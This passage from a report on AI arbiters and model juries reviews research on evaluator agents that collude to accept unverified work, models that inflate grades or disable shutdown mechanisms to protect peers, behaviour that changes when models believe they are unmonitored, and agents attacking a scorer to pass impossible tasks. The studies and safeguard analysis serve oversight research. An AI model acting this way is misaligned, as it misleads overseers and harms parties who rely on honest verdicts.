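| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

The formula predicts higher rates of unverified acceptance for models that do better work, because their partners are more often right. The table fits this only loosely, since Gemini 3.7 Flash has the highest rate and one of the lowest task scores.

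The change usually began in the private notes that the agents wrote after each episode. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in its next verdict 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

"Collusion" may be too strong a word for some of this. Accepting earned more points whatever the other agent did, so each agent could have learned to accept without any coordination. Most of the accepted work was also correct. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied 45 pairs in the same game, and only nine began with an explicit agreement in the chat (five Gemini pairs and four DeepSeek pairs).

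### Does it end when the incentive does?

Cahyono tested what keeps this behaviour going once it has started. The tasks were all code checks, and the message limit was tighter than in the original study. Cahyono saved each pair's history when both agents had accepted without a log for the second time, then resumed it repeatedly with one thing changed. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in total.

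| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
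| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.*

Pairs never started colluding without a reward, but those that had started usually continued once the rewards stopped. DeepSeek pairs accepted every time, even after a notice that rewards had ended.

The penalty is the nearest equivalent to Tirole's remedy, and it should have worked if the agents had been trying only to maximize their points. With the penalty, accepting without the log earned at most 10 − 10 = 0, while rejecting could never earn less than 0, however good the other agent's work was. But an unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any of the three models. The agents had only four episodes to learn from it, so it might have worked better in a longer trial. An audit message that named the violation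 had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other two.

When Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the new agent always rejected, which ended the pair's collusion. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in most of its verdicts (73% for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini). Because it got no leniency in return, its own leniency looks more like a habit than a bargain. The partner still had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna agents had accepted 88% of the time with their original partners, and Gemini agents 100%.

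If the reward continued, replacing one agent often only delayed collusion. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, whether one agent or both were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the replacement was a different model.

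The behaviour persisted through the agents' memories. Wiping both agents' memories ended it in every history, but deleting just one of the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts left at least some of it in eight of the nine combinations of model and deletion.

In the remaining test, Cahyono removed the original cause of the collusion by telling the agents that they could now send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. Among agents that had been colluding, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted 0 of 45 faulty pieces of work, and Gemini accepted 2 of 45. These rates were about the same as for agents with no history, so the colluding agents could still check evidence properly when they received it.

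These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono included only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The agents also kept a full transcript of their past, whereas a typical arbitration service builds a new prompt for each case. An arbiter that doesn't remember a seller can't form a habit of colluding with it in this way. The risk would return if the service gave the arbiter its own past awards as precedents, because leniency in those awards might carry over to new cases.

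### Training an agent to demand evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to change the agents themselves. One option was to punish wrong acceptances more heavily. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1 and a wrong acceptance costs 1 + λ. Without evidence, rejecting is the better choice only if

λ > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

More reliable agents need a larger extra penalty to make them check. At *p* = 0.87, the penalty has to be above about 11, and the required amount grows without limit as *p* approaches 1.

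PROVE avoids this by rewarding a verdict according to the evidence behind it. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. If it hasn't, rejecting scores 0 and accepting scores −1, even if the work is correct. An ordinary program checks whether the log arrived, so the training doesn't depend on another model's judgment. The agents still received the original points and feedback while playing.

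After training on 192 interactions, Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 1.0% of episodes on new task sequences, down from 65.0%. It did 86.5% of its own tasks correctly, compared with 87.0% before training. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

When the complete log arrived, the trained model accepted the work 92.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as before training, so it hadn't just learned to reject everything. In the version of the game where agents could send a complete log, it still accepted some work without one, although in most of those cases all or nearly all of the log had arrived in some form.

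Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover rules that require judgment to assess the evidence. A service could train an arbiter to refuse to release money without a signed delivery record, since a program can check for the record, but it couldn't use the same method to teach the arbiter what "valid" means. The experiment also covered only one game, so the training might not carry over to a different evidence rule.

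### Evaluators that protect another agent

A model may also change its verdict because of what would happen to the agent it is judging. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models routine tasks at an invented company. Doing the tasks properly would lead to another AI agent being shut down, and nobody asked the models to protect that agent. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

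*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes the two scenarios that required an assessment. In one, the model graded the other agent's finances A, B or C. The accounts showed losses, which called for a C, and a C meant shutdown. In the other, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the researchers had designed to fall below the pass mark. The researchers took the share of runs in which the model raised the result above the shutdown line and subtracted the share in which it did so when the documents didn't mention shutdown. This removes the effect of ordinary lenient marking.

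All eight models protected the other agent in some way, and more so if their records showed that it had cooperated with them before. The highest rate was 99%, but this covers every kind of behaviour in the study, not just altered assessments. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. That is much less like an arbiter's work than grading too generously, which Gemini 3 Pro did by making up technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other agent deserved an appeals process. An arbiter that refused openly would leave the money in escrow, but the service would at least know about it.

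*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Its rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini and reduced it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models tested, there was no significant difference in protection between the human and the AI agent, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be loyalty among AI systems. A reluctance to cause serious harm to anyone would fit the results better, though neither study identified the cause. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the institute behind the original research, explains that "peer-preservation"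 describes what the models did and doesn't imply genuine intent.

The set-up gives several reasons for caution. The company and the history of cooperation were invented, and the standard prompt told the model that it didn't need permission to complete its task. A small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracted the scores from the transcripts. Kahn notes that Google DeepMind researchers had traced earlier findings of models protecting themselves largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. But Dawn Song, who led the new research, says her team's prompts contained no such language. The behaviour also varies between models. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang gave four models decisions about shutting down themselves or another model. Some overrode the instructions, some refused on ethical grounds and some complied.

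An agent wouldn't normally be shut down for losing 400 dollars, but if a marketplace removed sellers' agents after a lost dispute, the arbiter might hesitate to rule against one. Human employees received similar protection, so the seller's agent might also make the arbiter hesitate by claiming that somebody would lose their job. Posner and Saran found that sympathy didn't sway GPT-4o in a legal appeal, so a clear contract may weaken the effect.

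### Would it happen in a dispute?

In the game with the work logs, both agents gained when both accepted, so nobody had a reason to object. In the address list dispute, a lenient verdict for the seller costs the buyer 400 dollars. The buyer's agent has its own record of 180 bounced messages and can challenge an award that doesn't account for them, so the service has a built-in check that the experiments lacked.

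The check works only if the buyer can recognise the problem and afford to complain. The buyer sees one award, and a colluding arbiter could give the same reasons for it as an honest arbiter that interprets "valid" as the seller does. An appeal could easily cost more than it is worth in a 400-dollar dispute. The seller may have hundreds of cases before the same arbiter while each buyer has one, so any relationship the arbiter forms will be with the seller.

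The incentive also differs. By the formula from Luo and colleagues, accepting without evidence is worthwhile only if *p* is above one half. It was about 87% in the game, but disputes that reach an arbiter should be more evenly balanced. If sellers deserve to win half of them, an arbiter learns nothing useful by siding with sellers automatically. If sellers deserve to win 70%, an arbiter that receives feedback on its verdicts could be right 70% of the time without reading the evidence. To discourage this, the extra penalty for a wrong release would have to be more than (2.8 − 2) / 0.3, or about 2.7, times the ordinary penalty.

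In practice, agents sometimes work together against a check. Luo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents in an OpenAI security evaluation coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an independent investigation, the agents wanted the scorer to give them a passing score on impossible tasks. Because the agents were targeting the scorer, this was closer to several parties manipulating an arbiter than to an arbiter colluding with one of them.

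### Can agents coordinate without communicating?

Tacit collusion would be easier if an arbiter and a party could predict each other's choices. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that economists had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A typical question offers five days and times, such as Saturday night or Monday morning. Participants choose separately and succeed if they pick the same option.

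If *n* participants choose among *m* options and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the chance that two participants picked at random made the same choice is

CI = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Multiplying this by *m* gives a score of about 1 for random choice and *m* for perfect agreement. Aharon and colleagues report that models from the same family coordinate substantially better. The table shows their scores for two model families on the Nottingham questions, under two instructions.

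| Group | Told only to pick an option | Told to match the other participant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The middle column suggests that much of the models' agreement would occur without any attempt to coordinate. When nobody asked them to match, people scored only 0.20 above chance, while Llama models scored 1.21 above. Trying to match raised the Llama models' score only to 1.50 above chance, so about 80% of their agreement beyond chance was there before they tried. The share is about 87% for Qwen and about 17% for people.

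Models from the same family tend to make similar choices because the models themselves are similar. More reasoning didn't improve the results, and the models often fell back on simple habits such as choosing the first option on the list. Most of the models were older open ones, and their answers had no consequences for a third party.

In the address list dispute, an arbiter and a seller's agent from the same model family might independently interpret "valid" the same way. That could decide the case, but it wouldn't be collusion, because neither would be responding to the other or breaking a rule. It would become tacit collusion if, for example, the seller's agent began leaving out its test results because it expected the arbiter to allow the omission, and the arbiter broke the service's rules by doing so.

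### Telling collusion from family preference

Collusion and family preference would both raise the seller's win rate, so an observer can't tell them apart from that rate alone. An observer with access to the arbiter can separate them by having it decide the same cases several times, with identical submissions but different information about the seller. The figures in this example are invented.

| Arbiter | Seller's win rate |
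|---|---|
| Different family, no record of the seller | 50% |
| Seller's family, no record of the seller | 55% |
| Seller's family, with a record of past dealings | 70% |

The increase from 50% to 55% doesn't depend on any relationship, so it points to family preference, unless the arbiters also differ in how they read contracts. The other 15 points come from the record. Reliably detecting a 15-point difference would take about 180 cases for each version of the arbiter (16 × 0.25 / 0.15²), by the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing two wordings.

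Even then, the record might be fair evidence, because a seller that has delivered 500 good lists may deserve some trust when its log conflicts with the buyer's. Potter and colleagues avoided this problem by basing the history of cooperation on simple games unrelated to the task. If such a record raises the seller's win rate, the arbiter is favoring the seller because of their relationship.

The observer would also have to compare the evidence that the seller's agent sends to different arbiters. If the agent sends the same evidence to all of them, the arbiter is biased but the two aren't coordinating. If the agent sends less evidence to this arbiter than to others, and the arbiter accepts it against the rules, tacit collusion is the more likely explanation. Explicit collusion should also leave an offer or an agreement in the messages, as it did in the nine pairs that Cahyono identified.

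Hiding the seller's identity is another test. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) examines a system in which three models assess a political statement from different positions and a supervisor model combines their views, which is similar to an arbiter hearing advocates. The supervisor's prompt names each advocate's model, and Dietrich recommends removing the names so that the supervisor can't favour a model it recognises. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the effect. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference stayed about the same when names were hidden, so an advantage that disappears when the name is hidden is probably not a preference for familiar text.

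All these tests assume that the arbiter behaves the same way when it is being tested as when it isn't. Potter and colleagues found that some models graded honestly when told that the company was monitoring them and protected the other agent when told that it wasn't. Dietrich therefore proposes running identical cases with and without signs of monitoring. If the seller wins more often without those signs, the other tests probably underestimate the problem.

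## Do panels and appeals correct a single arbiter's errors?

Researchers measured most of the faults described so far in one model at a time. If models have different faults, a panel of different models voting on a dispute should cancel some of them out, and a party that still loses unfairly could appeal to a larger panel. Internet Court, which runs on a blockchain network called GenLayer, relies on both panels and appeals.

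### How Internet Court decides a case

A March listing by Heurist (2026), which hosts add-on skills for AI agents, describes a system in which two agents can register an agreement that sets out what has to happen, what counts as evidence and how to judge it. If they don't later agree on the outcome, they submit evidence, and a jury of language models finds for party A, finds for party B or returns "undetermined".

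The jury starts with five jurors, which are computers running different language models. As GenLayer describes the process, one juror, the leader, decides the case and proposes a result. The others examine the case themselves and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal only after voting. If a majority accepts the proposal, anyone can appeal within a fixed period. The first appeal goes to a panel of 11, the next to a panel of 23, and so on. If the majority rejects the proposal, another leader proposes a result. When no proposal wins a majority, the contract does nothing, so in the address list dispute the 400 dollars would stay in escrow.

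Encryption stops jurors from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't hide the leader's proposal. Each juror's software receives the proposal before voting, and the contract's developer decides how much of it the juror's model sees. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* recommends that, for most contracts, the model decide the case itself and ordinary code then check whether its decision matches the leader's. In a looser version, the model judges whether its own answer and the leader's are equivalent.

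A developer can also skip the independent decision. In GenLayer's source code, the model then receives the evidence, the leader's answer and a list of criteria, and only judges whether that answer is acceptable. GenLayer advises against this for settlements, but it isn't clear which approach Internet Court uses.

Live cases provide little evidence so far. In March, agreements ran on a test network. In July, according to Enter.co, the GenLayer Foundation expected to launch its main network in the fourth quarter of 2026. Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* describes the court's use as limited and gives the example of Collective Memory, a social platform that pays people for photos and videos and uses GenLayer to assess disputed images. These aren't disputes between two agents over a deal. The reported case volumes conflict and come from the company, so they aren't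 reliable evidence of how many cases were genuine disputes between agents. The argument for panels therefore depends on theory and on experiments with language-model judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

GenLayer bases its design on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of jurors choose between two verdicts and each is right with probability *p*. If their votes are independent, the majority is right with probability

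P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*,*k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. The theorem requires that *p* be above one half and that the votes be independent, so that one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. When both conditions hold, a larger panel is always more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If the votes are independent but *p* is below one half, adding jurors always lowers the panel's accuracy, which approaches zero.

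| Jurors | Each right in 80% of cases | Each right in 40% of cases | Mixed caseload (80% on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 84.9% |
| 23 | 99.9% | 16.4% | 83.3% |

A capable model could be right less than 50% of the time on a class of cases in which most models make the same wrong assumption. In the Thai bar exam study, 22 of the 26 models filled a gap in the marking rules in roughly the same way. For example, a trade might count a customer's email address as "valid" if it has the correct form and a working mail server. If most models assume that a valid address also accepts mail, each juror might correctly find for the seller only 40% of the time. An appeal from 5 jurors to 11 would then reduce the chance of the correct verdict from 31.7% to 24.7%.

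The last column of the table gives the result for a service that hears both kinds of case. Each juror is right 90% of the time in four fifths of the disputes and 40% of the time in the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. A panel of five raises this to 85.7%, short of the 94.2% that the theorem seems to imply. Larger panels do slightly worse, because five jurors already decide nearly all the easier cases correctly and adding more makes the panel wrong more often on the harder ones. An operator that knew only its jurors' average accuracy couldn't detect this.

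### Models make the same mistakes

The mixed caseload breaks the independence condition, because a juror that errs probably has one of the harder cases, which the others are likely to get wrong too. Statisticians measure this dependence with the correlation ρ between two jurors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both jurors always err on the same cases.

If each of *n* votes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent votes would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

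*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Eleven jurors whose votes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent jurors (11/6 ≈ 1.8). Adding more jurors can't raise this effective size above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. These figures assume that all votes are equally variable and all pairs equally correlated.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. In the main test, MNLI, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models was 0.391, which gives an effective panel size of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. A second method, which doesn't assume that every pair of models is equally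 correlated, gave almost the same result.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the nine models had made their usual kinds of mistakes independently.

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the better explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
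| RewardBench, choosing the better answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did better than the panel in three of the four tests and nearly as well in the fourth. A service would need cases with known answers to find out which judge is best, so a panel might still be safer than choosing one without testing. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. On MNLI, asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

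A unanimous verdict was also less reliable than one from independent jurors would be. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models had voted independently. When the models disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, so a split vote is a useful warning. Sending every split case to a perfect reviewer would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but the reviewer would have had to check 68% of the cases.

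Some of the errors on MNLI may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the human annotators often disagreed. But the correlation was higher on RewardBench (0.44), which has fixed correct answers. The models were also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and they didn't read evidence from opposing parties. If Internet Court's jurors were as correlated as Kohli's models were on MNLI, its first panel of five would have an effective size of 1.95. Appeals to 11 and 23 jurors would raise that only to 2.24 and 2.40.

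Even these small increases might not make the verdicts more accurate. In the mixed caseload, where the correlation between jurors is only 0.25, the effective size grows from 2.5 with five jurors to 3.5 with 23, yet accuracy falls from 85.7% to 83.3%. The formula measures how much random variation remains after averaging the votes, not whether the average gives the right verdict.

### Do different or stronger models help?

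Kohli found that choosing jurors from different developers did very little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective size fell to 1.93.

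Stronger models also tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a test of matching résumés to jobs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after controlling for shared developers and, where the data included it, shared architecture.

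One possible reason is that strong models make few errors except on questions that are misleading or have a faulty answer key. Their shared mistakes would then be weaker evidence of how they would decide an ordinary dispute. The measure is also poorly suited to disputes with only two possible verdicts, because two jurors that are both wrong must agree. The relevant quantity in those disputes is how often jurors are wrong on the same case, which Kohli's correlation measures. Stronger jurors should still make fewer mistakes overall, but the theorem implies that combining them should help less.

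Human panels seem to contain more independent opinions than model panels. Kohli estimated from the 100 annotators' answers that panels of ten people have an effective size of between 4.0 and 5.8. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that a few human reviewers might contribute more to an appeal than many additional models.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

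An operator who doesn't know the correct verdicts might treat agreement among jurors as evidence that they are right. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models rated each answer on its language, whether it contained invented claims, and how well it met the task's requirements.

For language, the average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.356, almost the same as the 0.357 between two people. But the correlation between a model and a person was only 0.207, or 58% of the human level, so the models agreed with one another partly for reasons that people didn't share. The model-person correlation was 66% of the human level for invented claims and 88% for task requirements, which a rater can check against the question.

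Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the ratings of several models and compared them with the average of two human raters. They reported each correlation as the angle whose cosine equals it, and extrapolated the results to an unlimited number of similar models.

| Criterion | One model | Five models | Unlimited models | One other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
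| Language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Invented claims | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging across models clearly helped on all three criteria, and the remaining gap on invented claims is small. But nearly all the benefit came from the first five models, and on two of the criteria even an unlimited number of models would not match one additional person. So for the address list, a panel should be more useful for checking whether the seller's report covers all 2,000 addresses than for deciding what buyers and sellers usually mean by "valid".

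These ratings don't establish that the people were right, since the people also disagreed with one another. Agents might intend their contract to have the meaning that most models would give it. But if the contract incorporates the customs of a human trade, a panel of models could be unanimous and still misread it.

### What jurors see before they vote

Jurors become less independent if they see another verdict first. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose this score at random from those below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

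Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw this record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points, and its pass rate fell by 14 percentage points. The experiment didn't isolate the score, so some of the effect may come from the other details in the record.

The same happened with categories, which are closer to an arbiter's verdict than scores are. On a company's human-labeled data, an earlier wrong label changed 10.18% of correct judgments and prevented 48% of error corrections. In the scoring task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the record reduced the effect.

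Other participants' opinions can also influence a judge, but the direction varies by model. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked six models to rate an answer from 1 to 5, both alone and alongside the answers of six invented people. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B tended to rate the same answer higher when all six people were right and lower when all six were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen barely changed. The models saw the invented people's answers, not their ratings, so the experiment doesn't directly test how a juror responds to seeing its colleagues' votes.

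Models that could revise their answers were more likely to follow a mistaken group. Guerra and colleagues chose a false claim for each question and used a classifier to estimate how strongly the models' answers supported it. Average support was 14.2% when a model answered the question again, 32.6% after it saw six people make the false claim, and 9.0% after it saw six people give the correct answer. If jurors discussed a case before voting, a mistaken majority could therefore do more harm than a correct majority would do good.

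GenLayer's sealed votes avoid that problem, and its recommended approach also protects jurors from the leader's influence by having them reach their own decision first. Jurors that only assess the leader's verdict are much more like the judges in the anchoring experiment. The same is true of new jurors in an appeal, who start by reviewing the existing result to decide whether to re-examine it.

### Which faults a mixed panel reduces

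Voting reduces the effect of a fault that only one juror has, but it can increase the effect of a fault that all the jurors share. The examples below assume that the jurors' votes are otherwise independent. The first two apply the 6.7-point family preference to evenly balanced disputes, and the last uses the false expert note that misled Claude Opus 4.7.

| Fault | Single arbiter | Panel of five |
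|---|---|---|
| One juror belongs to the seller's model family | Seller wins 56.7% | Seller wins 52.5% |
| All the jurors belong to the seller's model family | Seller wins 56.7% | Seller wins 62.4% |
| One juror obeys a planted instruction, and the others are right 80% of the time | 0% correct | 81.9% correct |
| A false expert note misleads every juror | Accuracy falls from 76.3% to 47.0% | Accuracy falls from 91.0% to 44.4% |

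A mixed panel is therefore a reasonable defence against one model's quirks, one model family's favouritism, and planted text that works on only one model. It offers little protection against an assumption that most models share or an invented citation that all models accept. A panel can worsen or reduce position bias. If every juror reads the buyer's submission first and favours the second text, the panel will favour sellers more strongly than a single arbiter would, but the bias mostly cancels out if the jurors lean in different directions.

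### Who chooses the panel

Changing a panel's members can change the winner even when the evidence stays the same. Awuni and colleagues' reference panel had one judge from each of their four model families. Panels with one judge from the same family as one of the two candidates reached a different outcome from the reference panel in 18.5% of comparisons. That is much more than the 6.7-point family preference, so most of the changes probably came from other differences between the judges.

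Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. So a party that could veto one family might influence many verdicts without choosing any jurors. A panel of only Gemma models differed from the reference in 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because Gemma tended to pick whichever text came first. These figures come from older open models and close comparisons, and would probably be lower for stronger models or clearer disputes. Awuni and colleagues warn that somebody could use such measurements to build a panel that favours one family.

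One model family can hold a majority on a panel even if nobody rigs the selection. If 40% of the available jurors ran models from one family and the service drew five at random, that family would hold a majority on 31.7% of panels. Increasing the panel to 11 jurors would lower the figure to 24.7%. But if 60% of the available jurors ran that family, the same increase would raise the figure from 68.3% to 75.3%. A service could prevent these majorities by limiting how many jurors on each panel may come from one family.

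GenLayer also lets the people who operate jurors customise the prompts that its built-in tools use to compare a juror's answer with the leader's. Different prompts might make the jurors slightly more independent, although Kohli found that rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the correlation between models. An operator could also write a prompt that makes its juror more willing to accept certain results.

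### What an appeal can correct

GenLayer's accounts differ on who hears an appeal. In its *Appeals Process*, new jurors join the original ones, but its overview describes a fresh, larger panel. The difference could affect the result. Suppose jurors are independent, each is right 80% of the time, and the first five have reached the wrong verdict. A fresh panel of 11 would correct it 98.8% of the time. If six new jurors joined the original five, who kept their votes, the combined panel would correct it 87.0% of the time.

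Both figures are far too optimistic if the jurors share errors. In the mixed caseload described above, 95% of the first panel's mistakes are in the harder fifth of the disputes. A fresh panel of 11 would correct only about 28% of all the first panel's mistakes. If every losing party appealed, the larger panel would correct about 40 wrong verdicts and overturn about 48 correct ones in every 1,000 cases.

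Nobody knows in advance which appeals deserve to succeed, so a system can't avoid this by hearing only those. Enter.co notes that the models in the Polymarket study couldn't reliably identify which markets people would dispute. GenLayer lets anyone who pays a bond appeal. It rewards people whose appeals are "correct", which in practice means that the later panel accepts them, and people whose appeals fail may lose the bond. The reward therefore encourages people to predict what the panel's models will decide, which isn't always what the contract requires.

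### Who can afford to appeal

Running more models should be the cheap part of an appeal. At an assumed three cents per juror, a panel of 23 would cost 69 cents, and the appellant, the other party or anybody else can pay the network's fees. The bond is more likely to deter people. If an appeal over a sum *S* succeeds with probability *q* and the party loses a bond *B* when it fails, then ignoring fees and rewards, it is worth bringing only if

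*qS* > (1 − *q*)*B*

In the mixed caseload, *q* is about 0.28 for a party the first panel wrongly ruled against. A buyer wrongly denied a 400-dollar refund would therefore do better not to appeal if the bond were more than about 157 dollars. A low bond would help such buyers, but it would also make it cheaper for parties that deserved to lose to appeal in the hope of a lucky reversal.

The seller, with thousands of similar contracts, can treat bonds as a business expense and appeal whenever the average gain exceeds the cost. It also benefits from a favourable precedent if the service shows past verdicts to later jurors. The buyer has only one case and may not be able to afford a bond.

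This could create an advantage even if every juror were impartial. Suppose each panel is equally likely to choose either reading of "valid". Without appeals, the seller wins half the time. If only the seller can afford to appeal, and a new, larger panel decides each appeal independently, the seller wins 75% of the time with one appeal available and 87.5% with two. Correlated jurors would repeat the first verdict more often, so the real advantage would probably be smaller. It would disappear only if the larger panels always agreed with the first one.

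## Which safeguards work, and how should an arbiter be tested?

The simplest safeguard is a contract that leaves the arbiter nothing to interpret. The two agents in the address list dispute could have agreed that an address is valid if it accepts a test message within three days of delivery, and named a third party to send the messages. Ordinary code could then have decided the dispute, and the order, length and style of the submissions would not have affected the result.

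Somebody has to foresee the disagreement to write a precise term, and the term can still be the wrong one. For example, some mail servers accept messages to any address at their domain, so a seller could pass this test with invented customers.

### An arbiter made of ordinary code

In Cognizant's demonstration, a rule-based arbiter sets prices. Agents can search and bargain but cannot commit anyone to a price. The buyer's side records the most it will pay, the seller's software submits a sealed bid with the least it will accept, and no language model chooses either number.

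Let *S* be the seller's floor and *U* the lower of the buyer's limit and the catalogue price. If *S* is above *U*, there is no deal. Otherwise the arbiter picks the price *p* that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

(*U* − *p*)(*p* − *S*), which is largest at *p* = (*U* + *S*)/2

If a holiday package has a catalogue price of 1,050 dollars, a floor of 910 dollars and a buyer's limit of 1,000 dollars, the price is 955 dollars. If the buyer's limit is 900 dollars instead, the arbiter returns no agreement.

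The same numbers always give the same price, so rhetoric can't change it. The parties can still misreport their numbers. A seller that claims a floor of 960 instead of 910 raises the price from 955 to 980. A buyer can also work out the seller's floor from the price and its own limit (2 × 955 − 1,000 = 910). Cognizant acknowledges both weaknesses, and that the formula ignores quality, timing and cancellation terms.

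Fixed rules can also favour whoever responds first. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) deals with agents whose requests are each valid but can't both succeed, as when two buyers want the last room. Rejecting all such conflicting requests removes the advantage of speed but may block useful activity.

Cognizant's formula requires two numbers on the same scale, so it can't settle a disagreement about which test of "valid" the contract requires. Someone has to choose the test before code can apply it. Averaging the parties' counts would give 1,870 valid addresses, 30 short of the required 1,900, so the buyer would win. But neither test produces that figure, and the seller could reverse the result by reporting 1,980.

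### Submissions in a common form

When a dispute does need a model, the service can still convert both submissions to plain text, which removes any advantage from headings and lists. This is worth doing because it takes almost no effort and formatting had a much larger effect than order on four of the five judges that Soumik tested.

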